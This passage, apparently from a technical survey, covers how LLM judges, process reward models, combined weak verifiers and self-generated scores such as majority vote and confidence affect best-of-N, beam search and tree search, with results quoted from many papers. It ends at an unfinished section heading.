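A search compares answers to the same question, but many accuracy figures pool answers to different questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a generator is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. A scorer that detects only difficulty gives every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.2. Across the whole pool, a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so a search using this scorer does no better than picking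 an answer at random.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 gave scores from 0 to 100 to four answers for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given.

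Easy comparisons inflate the figures further. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. A smaller test on 500 prompts compared five judges:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
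| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

If quality and error are both normally distributed, the gain from best-of-N equals a perfect scorer's gain multiplied by the correlation between score and quality. The last two columns agree to within six points, so the correlation within prompts was a good estimate of the share of a perfect scorer's gain that the search would achieve with four candidates. The correlation over all answers overstated the gain but ranked the five judges correctly, so it can help someone choose between judges tested on the same answers.

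The test answers should also come from the generator used in the search. Most of the answers in Landesberg's main test came from different models or different instructions, which can make them easier to tell apart than repeated answers from one model. In a pilot where one generator wrote all four answers, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2% of the possible gain. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the size of the shortfall is very uncertain. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests with known correct answers by drawing all 32 answers to a question from the same model.

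Landesberg rescaled each judge's scores to match the reference scores better while keeping their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed the gain from selection, because best-of-N uses only the order.

### Buying accuracy with more computation

An alternative to training a better reward model is to use more computation on each judgement. LLM judges tend to use few distinct scores, and GPT-5 gave equal scores in two thirds of Landesberg's comparisons. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid most ties by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives one answer an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4, and another answer 60% and 40%, it would report a 5 for both, but their average scores are 4.8 and 4.6.

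They tested the method on Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Using the probabilities of 20 score levels instead of only the most likely level raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Splitting the judgement into three criteria (whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and avoided errors) gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

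Breaking ties is useful only if the resulting preference is right more often than wrong. Kwok and colleagues repeated a comparison 100 times on one database task. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and gave a tie 88 times, so with random tie-breaking it would be right about 56% of the time. Using average scores removed the ties, and the correct attempt scored higher 69 times on the five-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

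Finer scores do not always make judgements more accurate. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. But in all four settings that used the stronger of two judges, ratings agreed with reference labels from three larger models less often than verdicts did. Language models trained on that judge's ratings still did better than those trained on its verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, so the benefit of fewer ties can outweigh some loss of accuracy in training.

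Kwok and colleagues also measured the effect on search. GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of Terminal-Bench tasks with one attempt, and using the full method to choose among five attempts raised this to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the method chose among three attempts, one from each of three models, and solved 78.2% of the issues. The best of the three models alone solved 76.8%, and perfect selection would have solved 84.4%.

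Each further repeat of an evaluation helped less, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to errors that the evaluations share on harder cases.

A judge can also compare two answers directly. In a test of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that this cut GPT-5's ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain it captured from 21% to 61%. A few very easy pairs inflated both shares. With four candidates and a strict limit on computation, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

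Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, use the computation to gather new evidence instead. Their system lists the task's requirements without seeing the agent's own account of its work, then runs checks on the files and programs the agent left behind. They compared it with LLM-as-a-Verifier on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some not. With the same underlying model, their system chose a successful attempt on 30 tasks and LLM-as-a-Verifier did so on 24. Kwok and colleagues' best published result, with a different model, corresponds to about 28 tasks.

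The comparison may favor the new system, because Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place succeeded. The new system sorts attempts into a few broad verdicts, which makes ties more likely. LLM-as-a-Verifier's scores were often very close, with 139 of 180 between 0.45 and 0.55, but they were rarely tied.

### Combining weak verifiers

Combining different verifiers may help more than running one repeatedly, because each can supply different evidence. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines up to 33 reward models and LLM judges, each with at most 72 billion parameters. The verifiers' success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points, so a plain average gives poor verifiers too much influence. With plenty of labelled answers, weighting the verifiers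 by accuracy beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points.

If a verifier accepts correct answers at rate t and incorrect ones at rate f, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. When several verifiers make independent errors and all accept an answer, these factors multiply. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has a factor of 9, so it contributes far more than one with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5, whose factor is only 1.2.

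Weaver estimates these true- and false-positive rates almost without labels, from how often verifiers agree. If a share c of all answers is correct, two verifiers i and j with independent errors both accept an answer with probability

$$c\,t_i t_j+(1-c)\,f_i f_j.$$

The left-hand quantity to match is the agreement rate in the data. A labelled sample of about 1% of the questions gives an estimate of c. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, more than enough to estimate every t and f.

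With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report average improvements of 14.5% over a single answer and 13.5% over majority vote. They also trained a 400-million-parameter network to imitate Weaver's combined scores. This network kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

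Shared errors are a particular problem for this method because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose two verifiers each accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer that both accept is correct 97% of the time. If the second verifier always copies the first, the true figure is 79%, the same as with one verifier, but a calculation that assumes independence still gives 97%. Verifiers that often make the same mistakes can also look more accurate than they are, and so receive too much weight. Reward models trained on similar data may well share mistakes, as Kohli's nine LLM judges did, which were worth only about two independent votes.

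## What changes when the reward model scores partial answers?

Best-of-N scores only finished answers, which wastes computation when answers are long. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the generator gets each step right half the time. About one complete solution in a million would have every step right. If a scorer could recognise a wrong step immediately, the generator could retry only that step, and would need about two attempts per step, or 40 in total. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that accurate scores for partial answers can exponentially reduce the computation a search needs in this way.

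A process reward model scores partial answers. Ideally, the score is the chance that the generator will reach a correct answer from that point. Computing this chance exactly is usually infeasible, so a common substitute is to have the generator finish many partial answers, check whether the results are correct, and train a network to predict those outcomes. The score is therefore a prediction, and its errors now affect which answers the generator writes.

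### Beam search and tree search, step by step

The beam width is the number of partial answers that beam search keeps at each step. Suppose the width is 2 and the search has kept two partial answers, A and B. The generator writes two continuations of each, and the process reward model scores A's continuations 0.8 and 0.7, and B's 0.6 and 0.3. The search keeps the top two, which both begin with A, and drops both that begin with B.

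Monte Carlo tree search keeps the weaker branches on record. A common rule, called UCT, follows the branch with the highest value of

$$\text{average score}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where n is the number of visits to that branch, N is the number of visits to the point where it splits off, and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose c is 0.5, branch A has an average score of 0.6 after ten visits, and branch B has 0.5 after two. The rule gives A 0.85 and B 1.06, so the next visit goes to B. If that visit scores only 0.1, B drops to 0.83 and the search returns to A.

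AlphaZero-style search, named after DeepMind's game-playing program, also favors steps to which the generator assigns high probability. It scores a new partial answer with a *value network*, a process reward model that predicts the eventual reward, so it doesn't have to generate the rest of the answer first.

### Two ways for errors to build up

In beam search, a good path that drops out cannot return. If the search has a 95% chance of keeping a good path at each step, the chance of keeping it for ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After twenty steps it is 36%. To have a 90% chance of keeping the path for ten steps, the search needs about a 99% chance at each step. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies beams ranked by the generator's own probabilities and points out that accurate scores at later steps cannot undo an early loss.

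The calculation assumes that only one path leads to the right answer. Often several beginnings can lead to it, and a generator sometimes corrects an earlier mistake, so actual losses can be smaller.

The search also selects at every step, so an error that favors one kind of step compounds. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator writes a string of letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability, and every string without a c is correct. Suppose the scores are perfect except that they are 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. A procedure that picks each letter in proportion to its probability times its score then chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 100 letters, a string of only a's is about 105 times as likely as it should be.

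This procedure still returns only correct strings, but they are less varied. If the scorer overvalued steps that tend to lead to wrong answers, the same repetition would lower accuracy.

### How accurate did the scorer have to be?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested this with CodeLlama-13B, which wrote database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. They first simulated scorers, or "discriminators", with a known accuracy τ. The simulation computed a program's correct score from the reference answer, then returned that score with probability τ and one minus that score otherwise.

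Tree search did worse than best-of-N with five samples when τ was 0.8 or below. It did better only when τ reached about 0.9, and it took at least 10 to 20 times as long. Repeated revision of one program usually did no better than best-of-N until the simulated scorer made no errors.

The language models of the time mostly fell short of this standard. Given a correct and an incorrect program, CodeLlama-13B scored the correct one higher in 49% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 64% to 72%. GPT-4-Turbo reached 76% on both sets of database queries and 94% on GSM8K, but Chen and colleagues considered it too expensive for the full searches. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was also given the result of running each program, its accuracy rose to about 90% on database queries.

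Tree search still gained little over best-of-N. On Spider, one of the database sets, best-of-N solved 70.3% of tasks and tree search solved 67.5% when the judge was a fine-tuned CodeLlama given the execution results. On GSM8K, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and also given execution results, best-of-N solved 47.6% and tree search solved 51.0%, but the researchers ran tree search on only 100 problems and found no significant difference.

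The 90% figure is not a general threshold. The simulated errors were random, whereas a real judge may misjudge the same kind of program every time. This tree search also completed each partial program before scoring it, so the judges never assessed an unfinished one. The scorer was also not the only cause of failure. In 17 of the 28 Spider tasks that best-of-N solved and tree search did not, the failure came from wrong scores. In the other 11, the search ended before finding a correct program.

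### Guided search against best-of-N

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) later tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 23 sets of mathematics problems, paired with its own process reward model, which was trained specifically to score steps. Best-of-N with eight answers solved 72.7% of problems on average, the better version of beam search solved 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search solved 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated substantially more text. At least one of eight ordinary answers was correct on 79.8% of problems, so a better scorer could have raised the best-of-N result.

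Searching more thoroughly for high-scoring steps did not help either. A search that kept only the highest-scoring next step solved 71.6% of problems when it chose from 6 candidates and 71.2% when it chose from 20. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that kept sampling next steps until a higher score no longer seemed worth more sampling, but it did significantly worse than best-of-N.

They trace this to unreliable scores in the middle of a solution. A step's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They describe this as reliability degrading with depth, but the scores were least reliable at the early steps.

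The correlation would fall somewhat even with a perfect reward model, because every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success before the first step, so no score could tell the attempts apart. The fall still means that beam search discards paths when there is least evidence about them. Monte Carlo tree search in this study used only the scores of finished answers, which may be why it kept up with beam search.

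The result covers one generator and one scorer, and other results are more mixed. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, used a Skywork process reward model on MATH-500. With Qwen2.5-3B as the generator, beam search solved 73% of problems, tree search 71% and best-of-N 61%. With Llama-3.1-8B, best-of-N solved the most at 62%, followed by tree search at 57% and beam search at 56%.

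Li and colleagues also varied the shape of the tree. Accuracy was highest with about five branches at each point and a depth of three to five steps, and larger trees did worse. They suspect that a more varied search finds more of the rare wrong answers that reward models score too highly. To counter this, they generate complete answers from a few promising beginnings, group them by final answer and add up the scores in each group. This method reached 76% accuracy with Qwen and 67% with Llama.

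Guiding search with a reward model seems to help most when the sampling budget is too small for independent attempts to find a right answer. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), search guided by a process reward model started more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew. When a scorer trained on final outcomes guided the search, repeated sampling caught up at 4 samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Guided search fell further behind on harder problems.

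### How wide should the beam be?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a largest useful width from the statistics of extreme values. They consider one selection among n continuations, of which one is right and the rest are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and every score contains an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The right continuation has one chance at a lucky error, while the wrong ones have n − 1. For large n, the luckiest of those errors averages about

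$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

The best wrong continuation is then expected to score as high as the right one when this equals Δ, which happens at

$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

In this version of beam search, each of k partial answers gets k continuations, so n is k² and the largest useful width is the square root of n̂, rounded down. This width grows quickly as the scorer improves. When Δ equals σ, n̂ is 2.6 and the width is 1, which means no search. The width is 2 when Δ is twice σ, and 9 when Δ is three times σ.

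But the formula doesn't show where search becomes harmful. With Δ at twice σ, n̂ is about 8. Among 16 continuations, the right one still gets the top score 59% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. The formula also assumes that there is only one right continuation, however large the pool is. If the share of right continuations stays the same as the pool grows, and the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, a larger pool never makes search less accurate. Dalal and colleagues call the width a conservative bound and say that search may keep helping beyond it.

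Their experiment compared a weak and a strong scorer on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The weak scorer was perplexity, a measure of the generator's own confidence in its text. The strong one was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model. The table shows the share of questions solved:

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
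| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that the largest useful width is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model. They inferred these widths from their results rather than calculating them from the formula, because they did not measure Δ or σ. They tested no width above 4 because a single run at width 4 took about a week of GPU time for one subject. The experiment clearly shows that the choice of scorer matters, but not at what width a good scorer stops benefiting from a wider beam.

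The declines with perplexity may have a different cause from the one in the theory. Perplexity rewards fluent text, so its errors may consistently favor certain wrong answers. Dalal and colleagues found 25 cases where the single attempt was right and the width-4 search was wrong, and in all of them the wrong answer scored higher. This is weak evidence for their mechanism, because a search for high scores will usually find higher ones whether or not the scores are accurate.

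### Overoptimization over a whole solution

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) extends this kind of analysis from one selection to a whole solution. A beam of width w loses every good path when at least w bad paths outscore all the good ones. A weak generator makes this more likely because it supplies fewer good continuations and more bad ones.

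If one of 16 continuations is good and Δ is twice σ, a beam of width 4 keeps the good one 89% of the time. The chance of keeping it through ten such steps is 30%. If Δ is three times σ, the chances are 98% for one step and 85% for ten. A search with several good continuations at each step would do better.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, *maximin search*, allows for the worst errors that the reward model could plausibly make. It assumes that similar partial answers tend to have similar scoring errors, so a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. The search therefore keeps the set of partial answers with the highest value of

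$$\sum_i s_i-B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of partial answer i, $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of i and j from 0 to 1, and B reflects how large the errors might be. Suppose the search keeps two partial answers and B is 0.5. The penalty is 1.0 if they are identical and 0.71 if they are unrelated. The search will therefore accept an unrelated second choice that scores up to 0.29 less than a copy of the first.

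They tested it with two small generators and a Skywork process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

| Generator | Parallel answers | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided beam | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

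Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search. These gains depend heavily on AIME, a competition set with only 30 problems per year, where a few extra solutions can double a low score. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the relative gains in their main results table range from 3% to 28%, depending on the generator and budget.

The theory is about overoptimization, but the experiments do not show accuracy falling with more search. Ordinary guided search did better with 64 parallel answers than with 16 in all eight combinations of generator and benchmark, though it often failed to beat best-of-N. A more varied beam gave better results with the same scores, but variety can't correct an error that affects all the available paths.

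### Letting the search go back

Backtracking addresses the problem of early decisions by letting the search undo them. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a procedure that moves at random up and down the tree of partial answers. It can add a step, with a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the score of the extended answer, or delete the last step, with a weight equal to the score of the current partial answer.

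Suppose the current partial answer scores 0.2. If every possible next step scores 0.1, going back has twice the weight of going forward, so the search deletes the last step two thirds of the time. If every possible next step scores 0.6, the search deletes the last step only a quarter of the time. Low scores for the next steps therefore count as evidence against the last step.

This works because a partial answer's score affects moves into it and out of it equally. The search visits an overrated partial answer more often, but also backs out of it more often. If the scores of complete answers are exact, errors in the partial scores affect how long the search takes but not which complete answers it eventually favors. Without exact final scores, VGB cannot remove the error entirely, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that it does not compound exponentially.

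VGB takes longer than a single pass, which needs one move per step. The number of moves VGB needs to complete an answer grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square in an improved version. The tests were also small, with tasks far from a long mathematical solution. In one, a tiny language model completed strings of brackets 32 symbols long, and no step-by-step alternative beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a 500-million-parameter model wrote test cases for a simple Python function.

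*Sequential Monte Carlo* never backtracks, but it prunes less strictly. It keeps many partial answers, weights each by its new score divided by its previous score, and draws the next set at random in proportion to the weights. A partial answer whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 gets a weight of 1.5, and one whose score falls from 0.4 to 0.2 gets 0.5. The second is less likely to be drawn, but it still can be.

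*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) works out how accurate the scores must be. The score of a partial answer should equal the average score of its possible next steps, and the gap between them is called the *Bellman error*. Over 100 steps, an error of up to 10% per step can compound to a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, while an error of up to 1% per step can compound to a factor of about 2.7.

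Zhu and Lu prove that when the error per step is at most on the order of 1/T, where T is the number of steps, the computation sequential Monte Carlo needs grows polynomially with length. With larger errors, the computation can grow exponentially in the worst case for any method. Rohatgi and colleagues can allow larger errors because they compare each score with its true value, so their measure already includes the error that builds up over the remaining steps. Both analyses treat the score of the complete answer as the goal, so neither method can correct a reward model that scores wrong final answers above correct ones.

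### Can the search tell when a score is unreliable?

A search could also give less weight to a score when the reward model is uncertain. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) run the process reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off, and use disagreement between the runs as a measure of uncertainty. A second trained model uses this measure to decide where to allocate computation. In their theoretical model, losses grow in proportion to the length of an ordinary guided search, but accounting for uncertainty can slow that growth. They report that the method reduced the harm from scoring errors on unfamiliar reasoning.

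*Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a scorer that predicts a range of plausible values for each partial answer. The search samples from these ranges to decide which partial answers to keep, so it sometimes keeps an uncertain one with a mediocre score. This method found correct answers to more problems than ordinary guided search did.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* reports that a similar method failed. The method used a separate network to predict when the process reward model was unreliable, and explored more continuations where the predicted uncertainty was high. The network did well on new examples similar to its training data. But in search, the method only matched beam search with ordinary instruction-following models, and with reasoning models its results got worse as the budget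 grew. This is probably because search produces unusual partial answers, on which the uncertainty predictions are no more reliable than the scores.

### When the search rule is at fault

Wei and colleagues name computing cost and reward quality as the two main bottlenecks of tree search. Two recent studies point to the rule that decides where the search goes next. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, compared AlphaZero-style search with a method they call ReSCALE, using the same fine-tuned Llama2-7B generator and the same value network. These are the average accuracies on GSM8K:

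| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

In the trees that led to wrong answers, AlphaZero-style search concentrated most of its visits on a few branches. It also tends to choose the most-visited first step, so an early preference could reinforce itself. Larger budgets made the imbalance worse.

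ReSCALE instead divides the visits using *sequential halving*. With 8 possible next steps and 24 visits, it gives each step one visit and drops the worse half. The remaining four get two visits each, and the best two of those get four each before the final choice. ReSCALE also adds random noise to the generator's preferences when it picks the initial candidates. In a separate test at 60.1% accuracy, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

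*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault in how tree search counts visits. A language model can express the same strategy in many ways, and standard UCT treats each wording as a separate branch. If five wordings of one strategy have two visits each, the exploration term for each is about 2.2 times as large as it would be for a single branch with ten visits, so the search keeps returning to a strategy it has already explored. Replacing the visit count with a learned count that groups similar branches, with no other change to UCT, gave better results than strong tree-search methods on 5 mathematical and 7 search benchmarks.

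The ReSCALE comparison shows that a decline in accuracy under heavier search does not prove the reward model is at fault. The value network was equally imperfect in both methods, yet accuracy rose slightly with ReSCALE and fell by three points with the other method. The scores may still have contributed to the decline, because they helped determine which branches the search visited too often. ReSCALE's gain from the middle budget to the largest was only half a point, less than the variation between its settings. Its better search rule therefore prevented the decline, but the result does not show that much more search would be worthwhile.

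## Why does search level off when the model scores its own answers?

Many tasks have no tests, proof checker or separately trained reward model. A search can then use a self-generated score, such as how many of the model's other answers agree with a candidate, how confident the model was while writing it, or how the model rates it when asked to check it. With enough samples, agreement selects the most common answer, confidence selects the most probable one, and self-judgement selects the one the model rates highest. Once the search has reached that answer, further sampling doesn't change the result, even if the answer is wrong. This applies to a fixed model at answer time, since training on self-generated scores changes the model.

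### Agreement settles on the most common answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question in 40% of samples and a particular wrong answer in 35%, with the rest scattered over many other answers. On a second question, the wrong answer has 40% and the right one 35%. After 20 samples, coverage is above 99.9% on both questions. The chance that majority vote returns the right answer develops very differently:

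| Samples | Right answer most common | Wrong answer most common | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 100 | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

More votes make the outcome on each question depend less on chance. After about ten samples, this improves the results on the first question exactly as much as it worsens them on the second, so the average stops rising.

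*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an extreme case from a 2024 AIME mathematics exam. Of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 200 solutions to one problem, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Across the exam's 15 problems, a vote among 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than a vote among 50.

Voting levels off earlier on some tasks than on others. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, found that its accuracy stopped rising at about 84% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. On MATH, more samples were still raising accuracy beyond 35%.

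### Confidence settles on the most probable text

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or parts of words). A search can use this probability as its score and return the most probable of N samples.

The most probable text may not contain the most common answer. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions reach the right answer, but they are worded in thousands of different ways, each with a probability below 0.1%. One short wrong solution has a probability of 2%. Majority vote returns the right answer if no wrong answer is as common. But the wrong solution gets a higher confidence score than any of the right ones, and it has a 95% chance of turning up within 150 samples. Once it does, the search returns it no matter how many more samples are drawn.

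Each additional token multiplies the score by a probability, which can only lower it, so this score also favors short answers. Many methods therefore use the average confidence per token instead.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use *sharpening* as the general term for shifting a model's output towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. They count a model as sharpened if, on nearly all questions, it puts most of its probability on those answers. Their theory mainly uses the probability the model gives the whole answer as the score.

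Sharpening can be worthwhile because computing the probability of a given answer is easy for a model, but finding its most probable answer may be hard. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A", two endings are equally likely, and after "B", only one ending is possible. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with "A" and produces an answer with a probability of 30%, even though the answer starting with "B" has a probability of 40%. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable answer only if that answer has more than half of the total probability. In the worst case, finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every instance.

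Sampling finds the model's most probable answer, y*, after 1/π(y*) attempts on average, where π(y*) is the probability of that answer. The average of 1/π(y*) over questions equals the coverage coefficient C from the analysis of best-of-N when the target always gives the model's most probable answer. This average depends heavily on questions where even the most probable answer is rare. If the most probable answer has a probability of 50% on half of the questions and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns a sharpened model only by sampling answers and looking up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C.

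These results concern reaching the model's top answer, and they assume that this answer is good. The experiments give some support for that assumption. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks, and on MATH, Phi-3.5-Mini's correct answers tended to be more probable than its wrong ones.

### Confident mistakes on hard problems

*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption can fail on hard problems. The paper measures confidence at each token by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the five most probable next tokens. The measure is 3.7 if one token has 96% and the other four have 1% each, and 1.6 if all five have 20%.

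On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had higher average confidence in its correct programs than in its wrong ones. But on problems it solved less than 20% of the time, its average confidence was higher for wrong programs (9.03) than for correct ones (8.79). Its confidence in wrong programs also varied more and had a long tail of very high values. Yano and colleagues also linked greater variation among wrong answers to declines in best-of-N performance with reward models.

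Kong and colleagues compared a single sampled answer with the answer that had the highest average confidence out of 64, using eight combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing by confidence did worse in seven of them, though in one case by only 0.1 points. With GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 68.0%. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench, which improved from 47.8% to 54.9%. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose at first as the number of samples increased, then dropped sharply, so a self-generated reward can cause accuracy to fall as well as level off.

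Kong and colleagues explain the model's confident mistakes as a failure to explore. A model that is already confident near the start of a hard problem may have settled on one approach without considering others. Correct solutions to hard problems tended to begin with lower confidence than wrong ones, but the gap tended to narrow towards the end. Kong and colleagues therefore score a solution by the model's confidence near the end minus three times its confidence near the start.

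With settings fixed in advance, applying this score to the reasoning before the final answer gave results ranging from 0.6 points worse than a single sample to 6.2 points better. The score improved most on average confidence for problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, a correct solution outscored a wrong one 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 47% to 50% for average confidence, so the new score is better than chance but still weak. The link to exploration is less certain than the confidence pattern itself, because low confidence near the start may only mean that there were many ways to phrase the next sentence.

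### Self-judgement and the generation-verification gap

A model can also read its finished answers and judge whether they are correct. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this improves accuracy. Its *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the model's own judgements, minus their accuracy before.

For one question and an accept-or-reject judgement, the gap is the precision ceiling minus the accuracy of a single answer. In the first example of such a ceiling, filtering raised the share of right answers from 30% to 79%, so the gap is 49 points. The gap must be small for a model that is nearly always right, so Song and colleagues also divide it by the largest possible improvement. In the example, this *relative gap* is 0.49/0.70, or about 70%.

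In one study, models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families generated 128 answers per question and judged each of their own answers once. On the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every judging method, even though they could solve some of the problems. When the models gave reasons before a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model.

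Two further tasks gave very different results. One was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as people type into a search engine. The other was a set of 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. The table shows three Qwen-2 models, with the better of two thresholds for the factual questions:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
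| Factual questions: gap | 0.04 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap | 0.04 points | −0.07 points | 17.0 points |

Song and colleagues expected the result on factual questions, because a model that never learned a fact can neither recall it nor recognise it. The sudoku result is more surprising. Checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, while filling in a large grid can be very hard, yet only the largest models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, improved noticeably. The researchers suspect that the smaller models couldn't check grids reliably because their training data included plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

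One judgement per answer may understate how well a model can judge its own answers. For Qwen-2 72B, three judging prompts used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65 points. The model evidently caught somewhat different mistakes with each prompt.

### Can a model improve without new information?

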